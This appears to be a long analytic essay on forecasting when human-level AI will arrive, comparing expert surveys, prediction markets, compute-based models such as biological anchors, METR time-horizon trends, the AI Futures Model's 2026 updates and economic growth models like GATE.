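The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. The institute also polls superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and about a thousand members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

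The panel's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from the spring 2026 round, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

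The 2050 date assumes that AGI will exist before 2100. Panelists first gave the probability of that, with a median of 80%, and then gave a date on the assumption that it would happen. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, which is half of 80%. Drawing a straight line between the experts' 50% and 75% dates puts the overall 50% point around 2057, about seven years later than the headline date. This estimate is rough, since medians of separate questions don't strictly combine like that.

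The question also resolves by a vote, since it asks when more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects a long dispute over whether a system counts should therefore give a later date than someone forecasting the technology alone. When the panel launched in 2025, a similar question asked panelists to forecast how their colleagues would vote among three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate or rapid. The institute presented the results as the probabilities of the scenarios. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the others to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for rapid. After a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, criticized the question, the institute revised both its report and the accompanying announcement, *Introducing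 LEAP*.

A panel lets the institute track how the same people's forecasts change. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose slightly, by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters on a ten-point scale of technological importance. About three quarters stayed within a point of their first answer.

Metaculus has moved much further. Grace and colleagues record its median for AGI as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In February 2026 the newsletter *AGI Timelines* still reported a median of 2031, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do well on a broad knowledge exam and on programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car with a robot body. LEAP's definition has no physical component, yet its date is almost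 two decades later.

Some of that difference must come from who is answering. LEAP invites its experts and includes many economists and policy researchers, while anyone can join Metaculus, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to forecast it. Metaculus users can also see the community's median before they enter their own forecast. This helps them correct careless mistakes, but it means a thousand of their forecasts contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

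### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score current forecasts of human-level AI, but many old ones have expired. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. More than a third of them put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions closely resembled amateurs', and failed predictions closely resembled those still open. The 2023 survey put HLMI 24 years away, and the 2026 panel's median for AGI is also 24 years away. Both fall within the 15-to-25-year range, the kind of pattern Armstrong and Sotala warned about. This may be a coincidence, since the 2016 survey gave 45 years.

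Forecasts of narrower milestones are a fairer test of the surveys. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026 and a bestselling book by 2049. Chatbots were writing decent essays by early 2023, and that year's respondents gave the bestseller at least an even chance within ten years. The 2023 respondents did worse on mathematics. Grace and colleagues report that they expected AI to write a bestseller about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem, which implies dates in the 2040s or early 2050s for the mathematics, but an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

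In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. This happened fourteen years before the deadline, which is consistent with the forecast because the experts had rated it more likely than not. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest METR time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

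We should expect to notice forecasts that are too late before those that are too early. If an expert says 2045 and the event happens in 2026, the error is visible immediately, but a forecast of 2035 that is too early can't be shown wrong until 2035. There are also signs that some forecasts were too early. Of the 18 tasks on the 2016 survey, respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15, which suggests they thought the earlier group had been too optimistic about those tasks. Judging by the evidence since 2022, though, the most important errors have been forecasts that were too late, and several groups made them together.

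### What an answer draws on

Surveys are most useful when each respondent adds knowledge that the other inputs lack. A researcher who has spent ten years on robot hands knows which problems have resisted every method, and none of that appears on a chart of training compute. Grace and colleagues tried to draw on this knowledge by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. The answers are based at least partly on each person's own experience. Extending them at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years to human level in the respondent's area, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation.

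People inside the leading companies should know more still, because they see new systems months before the public does. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, argues in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that they have also been "among the most right about recent progress", if too optimistic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the people at the labs.

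Private information would produce that gap, but so would selection. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and once there they hear the same arguments from their coworkers. Anthropic's staff also have a financial and professional stake in the answer. Access to the same information doesn't seem to produce agreement, since Sarma and colleagues report that even coworkers with similar backgrounds and the same evidence often disagree sharply about timelines.

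The argument that survey answers mostly repeat public material starts from the fact that few respondents have thought hard about timing. Even the answers of those who have may not be independent. A forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suggests that people in the AI safety community may be counting each other's dates as separate evidence when those dates may all go back to about ten people. The post recommends that people say where their dates came from. Its examples include someone who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into the biological anchors model and someone who defers to Cotra. One commenter thinks Cotra's training requirements are too high by orders of magnitude but still calls hers the best public model by many measures.

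Published lists of forecasts have the same problem. Grace and colleagues compare their results with forecasts based on explicit models, including biological anchors (median 2052), and forecasts based on judgment. The judgment list includes a median of 2040 labeled as the view of AI safety experts, which comes from Cotra's 2022 update of her own timelines, and a median of 2060 from Karnofsky, whose probabilities rested largely on biological anchors. So three entries in two supposedly different categories trace back to one report. Survey respondents are less affected because most of them have probably never read Cotra, but they do read the same news as each other.

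If technical knowledge drove the experts' answers, they should differ from those of superforecasters, who are mostly skilled generalists. In LEAP, the two groups' AGI dates were three years apart, and their forecasts of the time horizon at the end of 2026 were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. Either the experts' knowledge adds little to what generalists can find in public, or its effect disappears in a median that also includes economists and policy staff. I lean toward the first explanation for the broad surveys. The second remains possible for lab employees, whose forecasts nobody has yet scored separately on enough questions.

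Asking survey respondents to predict each other's answers can help separate private knowledge from repetition. If many experts hold similar private evidence without knowing that others hold it too, each will underestimate how far colleagues lean the same way, and the actual median will be further in that direction than the predicted one. If they all work from the same public material, they should predict each other well. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey on computers that might have experiences of their own, tried this with a question about future public opinion. All four groups of experts underestimated their peers' answers, by between 3.6 and 8.4 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. No large timeline survey seems to have included such a question, though it would add only one line to the questionnaire.

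If researchers had private knowledge, their forecast dates should have shifted before the public news arrived. The 2022 survey closed in early August, less than four months before ChatGPT appeared, and its HLMI date was one year earlier than the 2016 survey's. The large shift came after ChatGPT. This suggests that conference authors in general did not have much private foresight, but we can infer little from it about the few hundred people then working on the largest models.

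The most direct test is to score experts against a plain extrapolation of public trends on questions that resolve within months. An expert who can't predict next year's time horizon more accurately than the trend does is unlikely to add much to it for 2045. LEAP collects the right forecasts for this test, and the institute could report the results separately for lab employees, academics and everyone else. It would also help to show a well-known published forecast to a random half of the panel before they answer. If their dates are closer to that forecast than the other half's, the size of the difference measures deference directly. Until someone runs these tests, the thousands of answers in a survey could be equivalent to anything from a handful of independent forecasts to barely more than one. The survey's question on slower hardware progress, and the compute estimates that Hadshar reviewed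 from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, provide partial evidence because they show how far respondents' dates depend on computing power.

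## Forecasts from computing power and capability trends

Unlike survey respondents, who can name a year without giving a reason, anyone who forecasts from computing power has to write down their assumptions as numbers. A critic can then change one number and see how far the forecast date moves.

### From a gap to a date

A forecast like Cotra's has four steps:

1. Estimate the training requirement, assuming the training methods of some base year.
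2. Project how much money a developer will put into its largest training run.
3. Project price-performance, which turns that money into FLOP.
4. Project algorithmic progress, which makes each FLOP go further.

Multiplying the last three together gives the effective compute of the largest training run in each future year. The forecast date is the year when this rising figure reaches the training requirement, which stays constant.

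If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, no graph is needed. Let C be the effective compute of today's largest run, R the training requirement and g the yearly growth factor. After t years the largest run has C × g^t. Setting that equal to R and taking logarithms gives

years = log(R / C) / log(g)

where R / C is the gap. GPT-3, OpenAI's big language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the middle of Cotra's range for the training requirement was around 10^35. That is a gap of roughly 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Suppose spending doubles each year, price-performance rises by 35% and algorithmic progress adds another 33%. Effective compute then grows about 3.6 times a year, and

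years = 12 / log10(3.6) = 12 / 0.556 ≈ 21.6

Counting from 2020, the curve meets the line around 2042.

The date depends on the logarithm of the requirement R, so setting R ten times too high makes the forecast only 1.8 years late. The growth rate g affects the whole wait, so raising it from 3.6 to 5 would shorten the wait from 21.6 years to about 17. Cotra's rate did turn out to be much too low, an error discussed in the later section on shared assumptions.

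Cotra's own median was about 2050, later than the simple formula gives, because she didn't assume constant growth. She projected that growth in spending on a single training run would slow as spending approached a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's yearly output. After that, further progress could come only from cheaper chips and better methods.

### Setting the training requirement

In 2020 the largest language models were far from able to do a scientist's job, and nobody could measure how much compute they would need to do it. Cotra instead used comparisons with brains and evolution, and gave each one a weight.

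| Comparison | How it sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since they first appeared, about 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| The genome | The cost of training a system with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Neural networks, in three versions | The cost of training a network that does about as much calculation per second as a brain | 65% |

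The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these would be enough. The three neural-network versions differ in how long the system must work before it gets feedback, from seconds in the version that needs the least computing power to years in the one that needs the most.

The lifetime figure comes from multiplying a brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP per second by the roughly 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, taken as the length of growing up. Choosing which comparison to use is harder than doing this calculation. The raw lifetime and evolution figures are 17 orders of magnitude apart, which is almost 31 years of growth at 3.6 times a year. The weights in the table are Cotra's judgment of which comparison is most apt, not experimental results, and a reader who finds evolution more convincing can move the median by many years without disputing any measurement.

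In 2023 the research group Epoch AI tried to replace the biology with measurements of language models, in a method it called the Direct Approach. The method uses scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that show how a model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human text. Its error has a minimum above zero because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The excess over that minimum measures how far the model's writing differs from human writing.

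The excess also fixes how much text an ideal judge would need in order to tell the two apart. If D is the excess error per token, in natural-log units, then

tokens needed ≈ ln(odds the judge wants) / D

A judge who starts undecided and wants to reach 99 to 1 needs 4.6 / D tokens. With D at 0.05, that is 92 tokens, about a paragraph. To get past the same judge for 10,000 tokens, the length of a scientific paper, a model would need D below 0.00046. Published scaling laws imply that halving D takes roughly 100 times as much compute. Getting from 0.05 to 0.00046 takes nearly seven halvings, or between 13 and 14 orders of magnitude. (The starting value here is only an example.)

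Epoch AI reasoned that a model could do scientists' work if nobody could distinguish its papers from theirs. It presented the resulting computing requirement as an upper bound, because an AI system might transform the world while still being easy to recognize, and because real judges are worse than ideal ones. The method doesn't use biological comparisons, but it still depends on a chosen length of text. If 1,000 tokens are enough instead of 10,000, the requirement falls by about 6.6 orders of magnitude, which brings the forecast date forward by 12 years if computing power grows 3.6 times a year.

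Estimating how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI is the most subjective step in any compute forecast. Chip prices and training budgets are recorded, and researchers can estimate algorithmic progress by training the same system with old methods and new ones. But nobody can observe the training requirement until someone has met it. Until then, the only evidence is that training runs of a given size didn't produce human-level AI, so the requirement was probably higher with the methods of the time.

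### Measuring what AI can already do

Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by extrapolating ability directly, and the most widely used measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt well over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In the usual form of that curve,

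log-odds of success = a − b × log(task length)

where a reflects how able the agent is and b how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because the agent has to be more reliable.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks, but the chance varies widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

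METR's measured time horizons have risen quickly since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the record in January 2026 was about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. She forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR's newest results appear in a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at tasks that take a person about a work week. He also reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

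The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of about 196 days over the full record since 2019, and 131 days for models released since 2023. Its older, smaller set of tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the test.

Individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval around Opus 4.6's 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do most of the test. METR warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Only five of the 31 long tasks in the January set had measured human completion times. The November set includes much longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are also estimates.

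These errors have a fairly small effect on forecast dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that moves a date by only about four months. The rerun did not test whether METR's better contractors took on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the doubling time wrong.

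In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a log scale. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models passed through this easier range between about 2023 and early 2025, so growth in their time horizons in those years probably overstates how much they improved. But horizons have kept growing at least as fast since then, in a range where Fithian found the relationship to be nearly a straight line.

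### Which horizon would automate a job?

To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to decide what horizon counts as automating a job. This assumption plays the same role as the training requirement, but people can debate it from experience. The table starts with a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and assumes it doubles every 3.6 months, counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

| Horizon taken to be enough | Doublings needed | Date |
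|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 2.1 | mid-2027 |
| One year | 5.6 | mid-2028 |
| Three years | 7.2 | early 2029 |
| Ten years | 9.0 | mid-2029 |

Two people who disagree by a factor of 120 about the right horizon make forecasts only about two years apart. This disagreement would matter little if everyone accepted the trend and the units.

METR itself gives several reasons why even an eight-hour horizon on its tasks wouldn't let AI do all jobs. The people whose times set the task lengths had no background on the project, like new hires, so an experienced employee would be faster. The tasks come from a few technical fields and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. AI agents did substantially worse when METR had people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

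The November update tried to measure some of this vaguer work. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and by Faisal's account, staff judged none of them good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above the bar", whereas every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Hong (2026) reports a similar result at Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Hong tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none reached the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability.

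OpenAI published data on its own staff's use of coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Google has released similar data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used both to estimate time horizons on real research work at 80% reliability. The estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Horizons projected from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

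If the ratio stayed fixed, it would delay the dates in the table by about a year and a half, since 33 is about five doublings and 41 a little more. Naam makes the stronger claim that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October. If so, the horizon on real work doubles more slowly, and the dates in the table are off by much more. But the internal figures are also biased, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. As agents improve, researchers give them harder tasks, including some that are impossible, so the success rate could stay flat while agents get much better. Naam discusses the problem of impossible tasks, and also the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, is far ahead. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to determine how fast the horizon on real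 work is growing.

Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fit much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Those who expect faster-than-exponential growth argue that an AI able to do any task a person can do would have an infinite horizon on this measure, so the doublings must eventually speed up.

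In spring 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos. Reaching one work-year from there takes 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that is 37 months, or about mid-2029. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it, reaching one work-year takes 25 months, and the horizon exceeds any finite length after 40 months. The 10% is arbitrary, and the data up to 2025 could not have confirmed it or ruled it out with any confidence.

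### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is the small research group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a couple of years. Its forecasting model combines the two approaches. Like biological anchors, it projects effective compute and estimates the year when compute will reach a required level. But it sets that level by extrapolating measured ability, and it includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, covered in the next section, applies the same loop to the wider economy.

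An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Until the summer of 2026, the requirement for reaching that point came from METR's horizons alone. For example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. At a steady four months per doubling, the cut from three years to one shortens the forecast by only about six months, but it was based on an impression of one model, not on any measurement of what coding jobs require.

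Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They therefore also set the requirement in two other ways, by revenue and by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

Uplift has a simple version that can be worked by hand. If u is the uplift today and d the doubling time of (u − 1), then

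months until an automated coder = d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where U is the uplift an automated coder would give. The subtraction is there because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo's median values were u = 2, d = 5 months and U = 20. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which leads from August 2026 to May 2028.

Estimates of u vary widely. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's April 2026 survey of its own staff gave an average of 4 times. The formula gives May 2029 if u is 1.2 and September 2027 if u is 4. The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's survey results rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means (u − 1) doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo used five months, after correcting for one unusually strong model and partly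 deferring to other researchers who thought growth was slower. One of them was his co-author Lifland, so the two men's versions of the model agree partly because Kokotajlo deferred to Lifland.

Revenue is a less direct measure, but it should rise as AI does more work that customers find useful. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the growth of the leading companies' combined revenue at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and 8 times, at an annual rate, in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times. Revenue doesn't depend on the choice of test tasks or on staff estimates of how much faster they work, but changes in prices or in how quickly businesses adopt a product can affect it even when the models stay the same.

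To the group's surprise, the three ways of setting the requirement gave quite similar dates. Lifland and colleagues called this "a somewhat encouraging sign" that the forecasts were robust, but said they remained very uncertain.

How encouraging the agreement between the three methods should be depends on what they share. Each method estimates the effective compute that an automated coder needs, and the model uses a single projection of effective compute to find the date when each requirement is met. If the projection is wrong, all three dates are wrong in the same direction. A future slowdown in compute, for instance, would delay all three.

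Some errors in E(t) don't affect the forecast. If the model overstates how fast effective compute grew in the past, it also overstates how much effective compute went with each doubling of the horizon or of uplift, and the two errors cancel. Errors about how growth will change don't cancel. These include any error in the most consequential part of the model, its claim about how much AI will speed up its own development.

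The inputs overlap too. When Anthropic releases a better coding model, its horizon rises, the company's engineers report more uplift and customers spend more, so one unusually good year pushes up all three trends. But the measures have different weaknesses. Uplift and revenue don't rely on METR's tidy tasks, so the match with them is a fair answer to a critic who says those tasks were the only reason for the early dates. It doesn't answer a critic who doubts the shared projection.

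Nor did it bring the forecasters themselves together. Each chose their own inputs and weights, and these were their August forecasts for an automated coder, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
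| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three colleagues using the same model and three anchors had medians up to 26 months apart and 90% dates up to 40 years apart. Much of the disagreement was about the later dates, where Lifland allowed a meaningful chance that progress would stall.

### November 2026

Less than three months later, the group changed its forecasts sharply because of an investigation by METR, which had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR looked at internal scores for released and unreleased models, along with computing and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration.

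Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

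*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted the estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028.

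The superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than the automated coder. A company would prefer it, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The August medians therefore aren't directly comparable with the November ones. The like-for-like comparison is with the earlier forecast from Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, who gave a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

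Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress implies that AI is helping researchers far more than twofold. If physical compute keeps growing as before, better methods have to supply the whole increase. Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute one unit a year. Doubling the total from two units to four means that methods must now contribute three, which is three times their old rate. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must now contribute 2.5 times their old rate.

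Research needs compute for experiments as well as people. If progress is proportional to the square root of each, speeding up methods two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra also allows for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and arrives at about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12.

In August, Kokotajlo estimated coding uplift at 2. Coding is only part of research, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be well ahead of what he was judging, but a fivefold difference in three months suggests that one of the figures is badly wrong. Cotra's 10 depends on the square root, which is a convenient assumption. If labor mattered more than experiments, a smaller uplift would produce the same pace.

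Lifland and colleagues supported the new dates with several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027. Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI now does gave late 2027. These extrapolations are less independent than they look, because nearly all of them describe Anthropic, and several start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic's employees say about themselves. If AI is helping Anthropic much more than its rivals, or if its staff overrate the help they get, most of the dates are too early.

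The group also reran its full model, keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027, three months after publication. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the median moved later. Filtering a model this way makes sense if its structure is right and only its inputs were off. Here the filter kept a small fraction of the runs, the ones with the most extreme settings. Lifland and colleagues say they haven't been able to work out why the model's forecast was wrong.

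## Economic growth models, base rates and market prices

The AI Futures Model tracks what happens when better AI speeds up AI research. Some economic growth models extend this loop to the whole economy, and they need nearly as many assumptions about compute as the biological anchors method does. The term "economic forecast" also covers methods that don't model chips or algorithms, such as extrapolating economic output since ancient times, reading bond prices or asking economists what they expect. Only these methods could serve as an independent check on a compute forecast.

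### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to readily automating all of them. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of any job, even a plumber's, and Davidson weighted them by their economic value in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if replacing people would be profitable and organizations could make the change within a year by giving it priority. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, roughly a tenth of its output.

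Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to make this estimate. It simulates a loop:

1. People invest in AI chips, chip research and software research.
2. The effective compute of the largest training run rises.
3. The larger run produces AI that can do a larger share of tasks.
4. AI takes over those tasks in the ordinary economy and in chip and software research, so output and research both speed up.
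5. Higher output pays for more investment, faster research makes each dollar go further, and the loop starts again.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* expresses this with three production functions, which are formulas relating inputs to output. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labor and effective compute, and the tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much the other tasks add to output.

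Davidson's method is to divide a distance by a speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do a fifth of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. For the speed, he started with a simple calculation and then added complications one at a time:

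| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Rising human investment only, simple calculation | 8 |
| The same, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI also automates research and production | 5 |
| Median after varying all the uncertain inputs | 3 |

Automation cuts the wait from 12 years to five. Running the model many times with different inputs cuts it further, to three years. In runs where training human-level AI takes little compute, the gap must also be small, so it is crossed quickly. AI research may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. A tenth of the runs take less than about ten months, and another tenth take more than 12 years.

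The model's median year for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 2043. The online description gives 2045, with a slightly longer takeoff of 3.6 years. Davidson used the same distribution of training requirements as biological anchors, which gave 2053 for the same event. The model's date is ten years earlier because it allows more spending on the largest training run, lets AI speed up its own development, and lets people use huge amounts of computing power to run AI systems as well as train them. If the training requirement is right, the ten-year difference is a reasonable estimate of how much the feedback loop matters.

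Davidson's model leaves out the data and practice environments that AI systems learn from. It also leaves out delays between developing a system and deploying it, so the modeled economy automates soon after capable AI exists. Both omissions probably make the takeoff too fast, though they affect the economic results more than the date when capable AI arrives.

### GATE

In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson chose how quickly spending on AI would rise. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, calculates that spending instead. In GATE, a planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital, following the plan that makes people best off over the long run.

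The AI development part of GATE turns this spending into effective compute. Research raises price-performance and software efficiency, with diminishing returns. Under the default settings, doubling the budget for chip research makes price-performance grow only about 10% faster. Each doubling of price-performance slows its further growth by about 5%, and each doubling of software efficiency slows its growth by about 20%. GATE also caps both and makes it very expensive to build chip factories quickly.

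The next part turns compute into automation. Let C be the effective compute of the largest training run, C₀ the level at which AI starts taking over new tasks and T the training requirement for doing all of them. Between C₀ and T,

share of tasks automated = 10% + 90% × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

By default, T is 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure Epoch AI took from Cotra, and C₀ is about 10^30.5 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore automates another 15% of tasks. Letting a system work longer on a problem can make up for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute.

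The last part turns automation into output, and most economists would expect growth to stall here because of the Baumol effect. If computers make some tasks nearly free, the tasks that still need people limit production. To see how strong this effect is in GATE, suppose that AI can do 30% of tasks in unlimited amounts and nobody moves to a new job. With the default setting, the economy's total labor input rises to only about 1.7 times its original level, because the other 70% of tasks hold it back. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, it rises to about 2.5 times, and output eventually rises by the same factor once buildings and machines have caught up. Spread over five years, that would be growth of about 20% a year.

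The full simulations give similar numbers. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, while explosive growth takes about 50–70% automation. They then combined three pessimistic assumptions: developers capture only a small part of the benefits of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can ever automate, and displaced workers never find new tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation, about as fast as the peak years of the East Asian economies, and became explosive around full automation.

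Some of GATE's other outputs are hard to believe. The default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The model's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. Assuming that developers capture less of the benefit and that investors are less certain only lowers this to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho think the gap is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they list other explanations, including expected regulation and errors in the model. I would put more weight on errors in the model, because a model that puts optimal investment so far above what investors spend of their own money is probably missing something they can see.

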